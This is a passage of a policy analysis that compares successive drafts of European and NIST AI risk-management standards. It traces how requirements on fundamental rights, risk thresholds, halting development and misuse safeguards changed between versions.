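The scope is the only part of prEN 18228 with an older version that is public. In February 2026, while a revised scope awaited approval, ETUC published a description of the draft that differs from the May text. The iTeh Standards catalogue page *AI Risk Management* has what seems to be the same older scope in Slovenian.

| Subject | Older scope | May 2026 scope |
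|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | Explicit consideration of their needs | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Possible impacts on individuals, organisations, markets and society | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Acceptable risk | Methods for determining whether safeguards achieve an acceptable level | Providers set criteria; no levels specified |
| Intended users | Organisations and individuals that provide, use or are affected by AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |

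These deletions from the scope do not show that providers now have less to do, because a scope contains no duties. Article 9 requires providers to consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups, which gives JTC 21 a strong reason to have kept that subject in the clauses. The row on acceptable risk most needs checking. JTC 21 weakened the standard if an earlier draft contained a required method for judging safeguards and the May draft only requires providers to write criteria. If the method is still in clauses 9 and 10, only the description changed.

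CEN and CENELEC have not published a reason for the new scope. JTC 21 most likely matched it to the Act, which places these duties on providers, and to the scope of ISO 14971, which the draft follows closely.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft on quality management referred readers to Annex F of prEN 18228 for fundamental rights. The May draft of prEN 18228 covers this subject in Annex C and has only Annexes A to E, plus Annex ZA. If the reference was correct, JTC 21 moved the annex on rights and removed or merged at least one other. The letter F does not show whether the old annex was binding, so there is no basis for saying that its status was downgraded.

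The catalogue of risks that the working group set aside in 2025 is still the best-documented cut, though it counts as a postponement. Annex A of the May draft lists five pages of example hazards and harms, which may include some material from the catalogue.

Where JTC 21 adapted definitions from the Act, it listed its edits and sometimes gave reasons. For example, it cut the final part of the definition of testing in real-world conditions, which tied such tests to conditions in the Act. It explained that a definition must be able to replace the term in a sentence, and that the passage referred to specific parts of the Act. A note elsewhere says that taking part in tests "can require informed consent". This is weaker than the Act's rules on consent, which still apply.

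The list of edits is incomplete. In the definition of a serious incident, JTC 21 replaced the Act's "Union law" with "applicable regulatory requirements" without listing the change. The new wording may be broader, since it could include national law.

### Fundamental rights in an annex

The process in prEN 18228 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a provider of hiring software cannot leave discrimination out of its analysis. The specific advice on rights is in Annex C, which covers how the protection of rights varies and how to establish acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". The annex is informative, so a provider can set its limit on discrimination by another method and still conform.

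Gornet and Maxwell (2024) pointed out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had ever used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on a maximum temperature for a toaster, but courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified, and they consider its purpose and the alternatives as well as its extent.

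The best argument for keeping Annex C informative is that a committee that set a permitted gap between men and women would be deciding how much unequal treatment society should tolerate. Some of the committee's members work for companies that sell the software. In a general position not specific to this draft, the consumer organisation ANEC holds that "standards must not decide fundamental rights" and wants legislators to define the essential requirements.

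Under the draft, the seller of the system decides what risk is acceptable. Critics anticipated this problem before the Act was final. Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* lists value judgements that standards bodies would face, beginning with Article 9. In *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence*, the digital rights network EDRi wanted legislators to settle the "legal and political elements" of risk management in that article. The final Act did not define "acceptable".

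ANEC's principle is a better reason to keep numerical limits on rights out of the standard than to make all the advice on rights optional. JTC 21 could require a provider to identify the rights at stake, record the views of the people affected and explain its limit, without deciding what the limit should be. These requirements would fit a standard that already consists largely of procedures.

### The Enquiry and the companion drafts

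The working group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the Enquiry, which began on 7 May 2026. Under the usual rules, the Enquiry would have closed on 30 July, or on 27 August with an extension. The result does not appear to be public.

Comment periods differed by country. The Greek consultation ran from 7 May to 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and SFS's Finnish consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for the German-English edition, after even an extended Enquiry would have closed. JTC 21 could still consider comments on that edition when it revises the text, but they came too late to influence the vote.

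Consumer, union, rights and industry groups do not seem to have published their comments on the May draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to prepare comments on an earlier committee version, but does not give the content of those comments. For the public stage, ANEC arranged a checklist that civil society groups could use to test the drafts against fundamental rights, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. Without the comments, outsiders cannot tell whether these groups asked for binding rights provisions or whether companies asked for looser criteria.

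The project could continue after a negative vote. According to ETUC, the quality management draft failed its Enquiry in January 2026 on both the number of members in favour and their share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The failure ruled out the shortcut agreed in October 2025, but the revised text still became the first harmonised standard for the Act. prEN 18228 is scheduled for publication on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the postponed rules for hiring software and similar systems apply.

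The other drafts for the Act are at different stages. The table uses the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* for the cybersecurity and oversight drafts, and ETUC's February newsletter for the rest.

| Draft | Subject | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission before its Enquiry (February 2026) |
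| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In revision; due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In revision; due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |

prEN 18228 lists the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight as a normative reference, so some or all of that draft's content counts as requirements of the risk standard. If JTC 21 weakens that content after the Enquiry, prEN 18228 could lose a safeguard even if its own text stays the same.

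## NIST's risk framework and generative AI profile, version by version

NIST publishes its drafts, so we can compare the texts themselves rather than only catalogue entries and previews. One of its two main AI documents, the AI Risk Management Framework, grew between its first draft in March 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023, although several of its recommendations became weaker. The other, the Generative AI Profile, is a companion for systems that produce text, images and other content. It shrank from more than 400 suggested actions in April 2024 to about 200 in July.

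Both texts have since lost some of their standing. President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the profile in January 2025, and the White House has called for a revision of the framework.

### How the framework grew

NIST wrote the framework under a 2020 law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. It asked the public for information, published a concept paper in December 2021 and held three workshops. NIST published the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 17 March and the second on 18 August. The final text is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

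The main part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. For a company that sells recruitment software, they would work roughly like this:

- Govern: the company sets policies and decides who is responsible for the risks of its software.
- Map: it works out who will use the software, for what, and which applicants could be harmed.
- Measure: it tests the software and tracks the risks it found.
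- Manage: it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do about them.

Each function contains recommended outcomes, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

| Function | Outcomes, March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Map | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Measure | 7 | 18 | 22 |
| Manage | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 44 | 60 | 72 |

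The Measure function grew the most, partly because the March draft put nearly all the properties to be tested into a single outcome and the August draft gave most of them their own. Version 1.0 added outcomes on keeping an inventory of AI systems, defining human oversight, documenting the remaining risks for buyers and users, and telling affected communities about incidents. It also includes an outcome on letting people report problems and appeal a system's results, as a rejected job applicant might want to do.

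### From twelve properties to seven

All three versions list the properties of a trustworthy AI system. The March draft grouped twelve properties into three classes. In August, NIST dropped the classes and combined the properties into seven "characteristics".

| March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, robustness (technical) | Valid and reliable | Valid and reliable |
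| Resilience or security (technical) | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient |
| Safety (socio-technical) | Safe | Safe |
| Explainability, interpretability (socio-technical) | Explainable and interpretable | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy (socio-technical) | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy-enhanced |
| Managing bias (socio-technical), fairness (guiding principle) | Fair and bias is managed | Fair with harmful bias managed |
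| Accountability, transparency (guiding principles) | Transparent and accountable | Accountable and transparent |

The shorter list merges the twelve properties without dropping any. Accuracy and robustness, for instance, are now part of "valid and reliable". Fairness, accountability and transparency gained from the change, because the March draft had called them "guiding principles" and left them off the list of things to measure. The August draft still had no outcome on measuring transparency and accountability, but version 1.0 has one.

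The text under the headings changed more than the list. The March draft called it "fundamental" to set an accuracy threshold that corresponds to acceptable risk. By August, NIST had cut that sentence and added a recommendation to report accuracy together with clearly defined test sets. Version 1.0 did not restore the threshold recommendation, but it asked for realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

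In its August definition of safety, NIST wrote that AI systems should not cause "physical or psychological harm" or endanger life, health, property or the environment. Version 1.0 leaves out physical and psychological harm. Both versions attribute the definition to the same ISO/IEC document, so NIST may simply have corrected a quotation. "Health" can include mental health, but the cut gives makers of companion chatbots a little more room to argue that the definition doesn't cover distress.

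### Bias and fairness

The March draft said of fairness that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", meaning that a system could pass every statistical test of fairness and still be one that nobody should build. NIST removed the sentence in August and did not restore it. It also removed the statement that a system cannot be fair if it contains harmful bias.

In their place, the August draft explains that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. A hiring tool could treat men and women equally and still be unusable for applicants with disabilities. Version 1.0 adds that such systems may worsen existing inequalities.

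The change from "bias is managed" to "harmful bias managed" could let a company label a bias harmless and leave it alone. However, the March draft also used the phrase "harmful bias", and all three versions say that bias is not always negative. The outcome under Measure became broader. In August it covered only "computational bias", which comes from data and algorithms. In version 1.0 it covers "fairness and bias" in general, including the way recruiters use a ranking.

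NIST cut the word "regularly" from the same outcome and from those on security and privacy. A company could read this as permission to test only once. But the introduction to the Measure function still recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation, so the cut probably has little effect.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every version of the framework states explicitly that it does not set a limit on risk, but the advice on how to set one changed.

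The March draft explained thresholds, the values that trigger a response when a system crosses them. It recommended setting them through policies and norms, which regulators and communities, among others, could establish. In August, NIST replaced thresholds with "risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. The August text states only that policies and norms "can" influence this tolerance. The change leaves more of the decision to the organisation that benefits from the system, much as prEN 18228 leaves the criteria to the provider.

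Version 1.0 restored some outside control. It recommends following existing rules on risk tolerance where a sector has them, and defining a "reasonable" tolerance where it does not. It also added to the safety outcome that the risk left after safeguards should not exceed the organisation's tolerance. A recruitment software company would have to show that it had met its own limit, although it could still choose a lenient one.

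### When to stop

The framework's strongest recommendation is its passage on stopping development. In March, NIST wrote only that thresholds could raise the question of "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all". In the August draft, NIST strengthened this to say that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents the highest risk. Version 1.0 kept those words but made the conditions for stopping vaguer.

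| Part of the passage | August 2022 | January 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "The highest risk" | "Unacceptable negative risk levels" | Depends more on the organisation's own judgement |
| Situations | A fixed list of three | The same three after "such as" | Wider |
| Imminent harm | "Negative impacts" | "Significant negative impacts" | Narrower |
| When work can resume | Risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | Risks are "sufficiently managed" | Probably weaker |

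The last change may matter most. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but the framework's options for responding to a risk also include transferring and accepting it. A company could therefore argue that it had "managed" a risk by insuring against it. Critics could reply that the risk was not "sufficiently" managed, but the August wording left less room for the company's argument.

The passage containing the words "should cease" is also in the introductory part of the framework, not in the Core. The matching outcome in the Core, Manage 1.1, is only that an organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed. A company that works from the tables of outcomes, as many probably do, would not see the stronger wording.

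### Outcomes that became weaker

The total of 72 outcomes hides some losses inside the Core.

| Subject | Earlier text | Version 1.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | March: benefits outweigh the risks. August: the comparison rests on an analysis | No such outcome | Result replaced by a procedure, then deleted |
| Affected communities (Measure 1.3) | August: the organisation consults them | It consults them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" | Narrower scope |
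| Outside feedback (Govern 5.1) | August: feedback from external stakeholders | Feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system | Possibly narrower scope |
| Intended use (Map 3.3) | August: specified, narrowed and documented | Specified and documented | Part of the recommendation deleted |
| Executives (Govern 2.3) | August: they "consider" decisions on risk to be their responsibility | They take responsibility | Strengthening |

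The first row shows the clearest weakening in the framework. Under the March draft, a provider of recruitment software would have had to conclude that the benefits were greater than the risks, ideally with an evaluation by an independent party. Under the August draft, an analysis was enough. Under version 1.0, organisations should still examine benefits and costs and, according to its introduction, take both into account when deciding whether to deploy. But no outcome in the Core now requires the benefits to be greater.

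The change to outside feedback is less certain. A developer could satisfy the literal wording of Govern 5.1 by asking colleagues in the sales department, who are outside the team. NIST probably did not intend this, because other outcomes in version 1.0 explicitly mention affected communities.

Some material that appears to have been cut was moved. The August draft had an outcome under Map on engaging with stakeholders during design. Version 1.0 no longer has it there, but an outcome at the end of Map covers regular engagement and feedback. A recommendation to measure all significant risks was also removed from Govern, but under Measure, organisations should now choose metrics for the risks they have mapped, starting with the most significant.

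### The practice guide that became a Playbook

The March draft reserved a third part for a "Practice Guide" with examples, which NIST had not yet written and planned from the start to publish only online. By August, NIST had dropped the third part from the framework and turned the guide into the Playbook, a separate resource with suggested actions and references. The Playbook draft at that point covered the Govern and Map functions.

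So NIST wrote the detail outside the framework rather than moving it out of an earlier text. Putting it in the Playbook did not make it less binding, because both documents are voluntary. The practical difference is that NIST can revise the Playbook more often. It accepts comments on the Playbook at any time and planned to review them twice a year, whereas it expected to hold a formal review of the framework by 2028. A contract that says "follow the NIST framework" may therefore leave out the most concrete advice, and one that includes the Playbook has to specify the date of the version it means.

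NIST also dropped the concept paper's "Implementation Tiers". It left them out of the March draft but offered to add them later if people found them helpful. Neither later version has them. A table comparing the framework's terms with those of the OECD, the proposed AI Act and a US executive order appeared in both drafts but not in version 1.0.

*NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, a FedScoop report, listed the main changes in August as clearer core outcomes, a new section on the audience and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Such summaries leave out the smaller edits. NIST's own account is not quite exact either. In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST says that the framework's guiding attributes "have remained intact" since work began, but one of them is being "pro-innovation", a word that the March draft did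 not contain.

### One company's comments and what happened to them

NIST rarely explains individual edits, so the comments on its drafts are the best evidence of where those edits came from. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 entries, including Amazon Web Services and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) from industry, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

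The list of commenters does not show what each one asked for. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America commented on the August draft, and version 1.0 added several references to copyright and other intellectual property. The association may have asked for them, but confirming that requires checking the wording of its submission. Some submissions are easier to check, such as the one from Amazon Web Services, which lists each proposed change with a comment.

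Avanade, a technology consultancy, wrote notes in the margins of both drafts, which makes the comparison even easier. The table shows some of its comments beside the next version.

| Draft | Avanade's comment | Next version | Did the text move that way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Distinguish security from resilience | Calls them "related but distinct" | Yes |
| March | The safety section seems to cover only physical harm | Adds psychological harm, which version 1.0 removes | Yes, for one version |
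| March | A risk indicator is not the same as a threshold | The whole explanation of thresholds is gone | Removed, not corrected |
| March | The outcomes under a heading on diversity and inclusion do not support it | The heading is about stakeholder engagement | Heading changed, outcomes not strengthened |
| August | Security concerns the system as well as its data | Covers the system and its data | Yes |
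| August | Finding "new markets" is not a standard benefit of mapping risks | The words are gone | Yes |
| August | Prioritisation depends on measuring risk, not on tolerance | A separate section on prioritisation, with the passage on stopping | Yes |
| August | Comparing "benefits versus impacts" is imprecise | The outcome is gone | Removed, not corrected |
| August | "Accountable" and "privacy-enhanced" do not describe a system properly | Both words remain | No |
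| August | Treat transparency and accountability separately | Still together | No |

NIST's text mostly moved towards Avanade's position on wording, but the list of characteristics did not change. This is to be expected late in a project, when a structural change takes much more work than a new word because every section that depends on the structure has to be rewritten.

In three comments, Avanade objected to unclear wording on thresholds, diversity, and benefits and risks, but it did not ask NIST to drop these subjects. Each time, NIST resolved the problem in the next version by removing the unclear text, along with some of its substance. A reviewer who wants to clarify a safeguard without losing it would do better to supply a replacement sentence.

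None of these matches proves that Avanade caused a change. Dozens of others commented, and NIST also heard opinions at its workshops. Avanade wrote more than thirty notes on the August draft, so some would have matched later edits by chance. For instance, it asked about UX/UI design, and version 1.0 mentions this among the skills needed to design AI systems. But the August draft already had a similar phrase a page later, which the editors could have copied.

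Some matches are still better evidence than others. The deletion of "new markets" is fairly convincing because few people are likely to have objected to such an obscure phrase. The separation of security from resilience is weaker evidence, since any security specialist might have asked for it. It would help to know how many other submissions made the same request and whether any asked for the opposite. A comment that NIST did not follow may also have had an effect, for example by stopping a change in the other direction.

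### The Generative AI Profile

Framework profiles apply the Core to a particular use or technology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write one for generative AI. On 29 April 2024, NIST opened for comment a draft with over 400 suggested actions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. *NIST's New Generative AI Profile* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, counts more than 200 in the final version, released on 26 July.

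The number of risks stayed the same. Hunton, another law firm, counted 12 in the April draft, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the final profile, also lists 12. NIST may have renamed some of them. A footnote in the final profile refers to "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", while the main list has "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". One action is labelled "Civil Rights violations", which is not on the list. Both labels look like remnants of an earlier version.

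NIST attached each action to an outcome in the framework and labelled it with the risks it addresses. The Govern function has 51 actions under outcomes 1.1 to 6.1, about a quarter of the profile. The only later Govern outcome is 6.2, on failures in other companies' systems. Many actions have more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than 51.

| Risk | Govern actions, 1.1 to 6.1 |
|---|---|
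| Components and data from other companies | 17 |
| Information integrity, such as disinformation | 14 |
| Information security | 14 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | 13 |
| Human-AI configuration, such as relying too much on a system | 12 |
| Intellectual property | 11 |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | 10 |
| Data privacy | 8 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 8 |
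| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 5 |
| Confabulation, or confident false statements | 3 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 |

The profile covers only some of the framework's outcomes because, according to NIST, the public working group that prepared the material concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and reporting incidents. Under Govern, the profile skips the outcomes on staff training, executive responsibility, diverse teams and building feedback into the design, although two actions elsewhere call for incident response teams to be diverse and properly trained. NIST said it might add missing outcomes later, so their absence from the final version does not by itself show that anyone cut them.

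The final version also leaves out "speculative risks" that could arise in more advanced systems. NIST explained that the profile covers risks for which evidence existed when it was written. This significantly limited a document about a fast-changing technology, but it also kept NIST from recommending safeguards against dangers that nobody yet knew how to test for.

### Actions on chemical and biological weapons

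The profile describes the risk that generative AI could make it easier for people without scientific training to find or combine dangerous knowledge. NIST judged in 2024 that the language models tested by then gave little help beyond an ordinary search engine. It was more cautious about specialised design tools for biology and chemistry, and recommended continued monitoring. Those language models are now more than two years old, and NIST has since addressed misuse in separate guidance.

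The 13 Govern actions on this risk fall into four groups:

- Five concern testing. They include evaluating capabilities and safeguards before release and afterwards, using independent evaluators, and making a test plan before developing a highly capable model.
- Four concern acceptable risk, such as setting minimum thresholds for approving a release and asking communities which uses are unacceptable.
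- Two concern limits: a policy on acceptable use and a plan for halting development or deployment.
- Two concern people. Companies should involve national security professionals where relevant and protect whistleblowers.

NIST could have kept each draft action on this risk, merged it with another, generalised it to cover several risks or deleted it. An action's label is not enough to tell which happened, because the final version has no list matching its actions to those in the draft. Finding out requires searching the whole final version for the same duty, including under other risks and outcomes.

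The wording of the final suggests that NIST made some of the actions more general. All 13 are also labelled with at least one other risk, and only the one on the test plan mentions CBRN in its text. Without the labels, a reader would not know that the other 12 relate to these weapons. However, NIST may have written them in general terms from the start.

Version 1.0 of the framework recommends that development and deployment cease if risks are unacceptable, for example when "catastrophic risks are present". The profile adapts this passage but replaces the example with "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording covers more situations, since the risk need not be catastrophic or already present. But the action attached to it is to re-evaluate the organisation's risk tolerance, and the next action is to devise a plan to halt. The older recommendation still applies, but a company that reads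 only the profile will see a recommendation to plan a halt in place of the recommendation to stop.

The whistleblower action covers people who report illegal conduct or harm that has already happened. It covers reports of a danger that has not yet caused harm only if the risk to public safety is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". An engineer with a reasonable worry but no test results might not qualify.

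### Comments on the profile

NIST lists 82 submissions on the April draft. Amazon, ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) commented, as did Apollo Research, METR and other organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI. About three-quarters arrived on 2 June, the last day. SIIA's submission came a day late, and Federal Register (2024), the official notice of the consultation, had warned that NIST might not consider late submissions.

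NIST's editorial board approved the final version on 25 July, less than eight weeks after the comment deadline. In that time, staff had to read the comments, cut the number of actions roughly in half and get the result through review. They could hardly have negotiated each deletion with the people who had commented on it, and NIST's process didn't require them to.

NIST documents one link between comments and text in the final version. It writes in a footnote that "some commenters" objected to the words "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they make AI systems sound human. NIST mentions both words but uses "confabulation" as its main term. It does not name the commenters in the footnote or say whether their objections changed its choice of term.

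The totals fit several explanations for the halving in the number of actions, so they aren't enough to establish whether industry associations or safety organisations influenced it. Companies often want shorter guidance and safety groups often want more detail, but an industry group may have asked to keep a specific action because its members already followed it, and a safety group may have wanted a shorter list so that the important actions stood out. Establishing who got what they asked for requires comparing each submission with particular actions.

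### Is the shorter profile better?

Supporters of the shorter version have a strong practical argument. Suppose a ten-person company that makes recruitment software needs half an hour to decide whether each action applies. Four hundred actions would take 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person, and two hundred would take half that. A small company might give up on the longer list and do nothing, which would protect applicants less than using a shorter list.

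The cut may also have removed repetition. NIST notes that the actions in the framework and the Playbook already apply to generative AI, so deleting a draft action that only repeated one of them would lose no guidance.

The number of actions also overstates the difference between the draft and the final version, because many of the remaining actions contain several duties. One Govern action lists nine factors to consider when ranking risks. Another, on buying AI from other companies, covers vendor assessments, continuous monitoring, policy changes and searches of incident databases. If NIST combined draft actions in this way, the final version could have half as many actions and still cover much of the same work.

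One argument against the shorter version is that the profile is voluntary, so a long list imposed no legal burden and companies could ignore the actions they didn't need. The specific actions are also the hardest for a company without its own experts to replace. "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks" is sound advice, but it gives no method, frequency or responsible person. A customer could copy a precise action into a contract and later check whether the supplier had done it. It would be much harder to show that a supplier had failed to engage in threat modeling.

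Combining actions also makes gaps harder to see. When nine factors share one entry, a company can consider only the easy ones and still tick off the whole entry.

The shorter profile is probably easier to use, and its Govern actions on CBRN risks kept several serious safeguards, including release thresholds and a plan to halt. It is plausible that the profile lost specific duties, but critics would have to prove this one action at a time, by naming an action in the April draft that has no equivalent in the July version, the framework or the Playbook.

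## NIST's misuse guidance and the revision called for by the White House

NIST does not put its documents to a vote, so national bodies cannot force it to finish one or stop it from cutting one. Its guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models has been a draft since July 2024. NIST is also revising its risk framework, finished in January 2023, on instructions from the White House.

### Two drafts on misuse

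NIST AI 800-1 covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or create sexual images of children. Its guidance is for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to public safety. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for such guidelines.

NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Both have seven objectives, each with practices, recommendations for carrying them out and suggestions on what to document.

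| No. | Objective, July 2024 | Objective, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing it | Plan to manage it |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorised access (if necessary) |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure the misuse risk of deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that the risk is managed before deployment | Mitigate the risk before deployments |
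| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose risk management practices |

The third objective now includes the words "if necessary," but the July text under that heading already contained the same condition. The change from "ensure" to "mitigate" in the fifth objective matters more, because the practices under it changed in the same direction.

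Several of the most demanding recommendations are weaker in the second draft, even though it is longer. The number of practices fell only from 21 to 20, and the number of appendices rose from two to five.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each threat | Match safeguards to the model's capabilities and consider the organisation's risk tolerance | Limit replaced by a procedure |
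| Decision on deployment | Modify, delay or cancel if the risk is too high | Modify or delay | Part of the recommendation deleted |
| Last resort in development | Change the plan or do not develop the model at all | Change the plan, including a delay if necessary | Weaker |
| Withdrawal of a model in use | If it shows "significant" misuse risk | If it shows "sufficiently extreme" misuse risk | Narrower |
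| Testers who try to defeat the safeguards | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence as one factor among several | Weaker |
| Who receives details of risk management | Independent recipients able to publicise deficiencies | Other companies and bodies in the supply chain, "as appropriate" | Purpose changed, independence deleted |
| Reports of problems | A process for concerns from employees and contractors | The same process, also open to the public | Wider |

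The most important change is the loss of thresholds. Under the July draft, a developer might have written down before training that it would not release a model able to guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's network, then compared its test results with that limit. The institute also suggested documenting the limit so that others could see it. Under the January draft, the developer decides which safeguards suit such a capability and explains why they are adequate. The developer should still record that a deployment's risk is within its "risk tolerances", but defining a tolerance for each threat is not among the recommended practices. NIST made a similar change to its risk framework in 2022, when it replaced thresholds with risk tolerance.

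The change in disclosure also removed a check on developers. The July draft recommended that they give information to people who were independent of the deployment decision and could reveal failings publicly. The January draft says the purpose of disclosure is to advance the science of AI safety, and it allows all the recipients to be other companies. It also says outside evaluators help keep developers accountable, but it no longer recommends giving them this role.

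The July draft had a separate practice on comparing the risk of theft with the organisation's tolerance before developing a more capable model, and on halting development if the risk was too high. The second draft drops this practice but moves most of its content to a recommendation under another one. Developers should still "adjust or halt further development", but only when the organisation is "made aware" of an increased risk, so a developer that does not look for the problem has less reason to stop. They should also develop a model that depends on secrecy only once the risk of unauthorised access is low enough, which preserves much of the earlier check.

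Other recommendations became more demanding. Developers should test a model during training as well as afterwards, and include plans for safety improvements in their public reports. They should also compare their forecasts with evidence of how people misuse similar models already on the market.

### Risk compared with what already exists

The January draft applies only to "marginal risk", the additional or new risk that a model introduces. The July draft had already recommended comparing a model with other tools available to an attacker, but it did not limit its scope to marginal risk.

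The limit is reasonable for a single model. A developer can do little about instructions that anyone can find in a library, and safeguards against them would inconvenience honest users for no benefit. But the institute included existing AI models in the baseline, so it rises whenever a company releases a better model.

Suppose a harmful task takes an amateur 100 days, and each of five successive models cuts the previous model's time by 10%. Each developer can describe its own contribution as small, but after the fifth release the task takes 59 days. A fixed threshold, such as "no model that brings the task below 70 days", would stop the fourth release, which cuts the time to 66 days. The second draft no longer recommends such a threshold, though it doesn't forbid one.

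### Other companies and open models

In July, the institute wrote that deployers, outside evaluators, government agencies and others had important roles but were not the document's focus. The January draft has a new section on eight groups:

- compute providers, such as cloud companies;
- platforms that host models;
- companies that adapt models, build applications or deploy them;
- app stores and other distribution platforms;
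- outside evaluators and auditors;
- academics and other researchers;
- government agencies;
- users and the public.

The section is a mild addition. These groups "should" put appropriate processes in place, but most of the specific steps use "can". For example, a hosting platform can adopt terms of service that discourage misuse and can monitor for violations. NIST does not use these verbs in the fixed senses of the ISO/IEC rules, but a company would probably still take "can" to mean that a step is optional.

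The institute also revised the advice on open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer block a user or withdraw the model, as it could if it offered the model only through its own servers. The July draft warned about this in both its practices and an appendix. The January version keeps the warning only in the appendix, which adds two suggestions. Developers can first offer a model through their own servers to observe its effects, and after releasing the weights they can work with hosting platforms to counter versions intended for misuse.

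For developers of open models, this is more useful than a warning alone. It also replaces a July recommendation to consider other ways of detecting misuse when attackers run a model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them. However, a reporting channel helps only if someone notices the misuse and reports it.

### Biology and cyber risk

The July draft mentioned biological, chemical and cyber risks but had no separate guidance on them. The second draft adds an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. A third describes ways to test models, from quiz questions to "uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system's help.

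The 16-page chemical and biological appendix suggests considering three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each attacker's knowledge, time, access to materials and skill with AI models. This gives testers a more specific task than "assess biological risk", because a model that adds nothing for a trained scientist may still help a beginner.

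In the appendix, the institute also expected government agencies to supply suitable threat profiles, because developers understand their models but agencies hold secret information about likely attackers. It did not explain what a developer should do if no profile arrived. According to a footnote, some section numbers in the appendix may not match the main text, so the institute probably still had editing to do.

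These appendices clearly add detail and could help a developer test a model well, but they use "can" and "may" for most of their advice. They also do not restore the July recommendation to decide in advance which result would be unacceptable.

### Which comments NIST acted on

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It lists five main updates: the appendix on testing, the two appendices on specific risks, the emphasis on marginal risk, the changes for open models and the guidance for the rest of the supply chain. It does not link any of them to a particular commenter, and it does not mention that the draft removed thresholds and the option to cancel a deployment.

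Groups with different aims were pleased with the result. The AI Alliance, an industry and research coalition that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed the supply chain guidance and greater detail on timelines in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), saying they were consistent with its earlier feedback. Both groups may have gotten changes they wanted, since NIST could add detail for one and flexibility for the other.

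Other requests can be compared with the text:

- IAPS, a think tank, responded to the July draft by asking for objectives that follow a model's life cycle. The institute kept the seven objectives in their original order but added a diagram that places them in the life cycle.
- SIIA, the software trade association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The second draft calls objectives "target" rather than "aspirational" outcomes, which is the opposite of the requested label. But a new footnote concedes that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, which is close to what SIIA meant.
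- The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents. The second draft has one, but so did the first, so this match is no evidence of influence.

NIST has not explained why it removed the thresholds. One possible reason is that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well enough to compare it with a limit, a difficulty that both drafts describe at length. Another is pressure from developers who did not want to publish their limits. The announcement does not favor either explanation.

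### A draft that never became final

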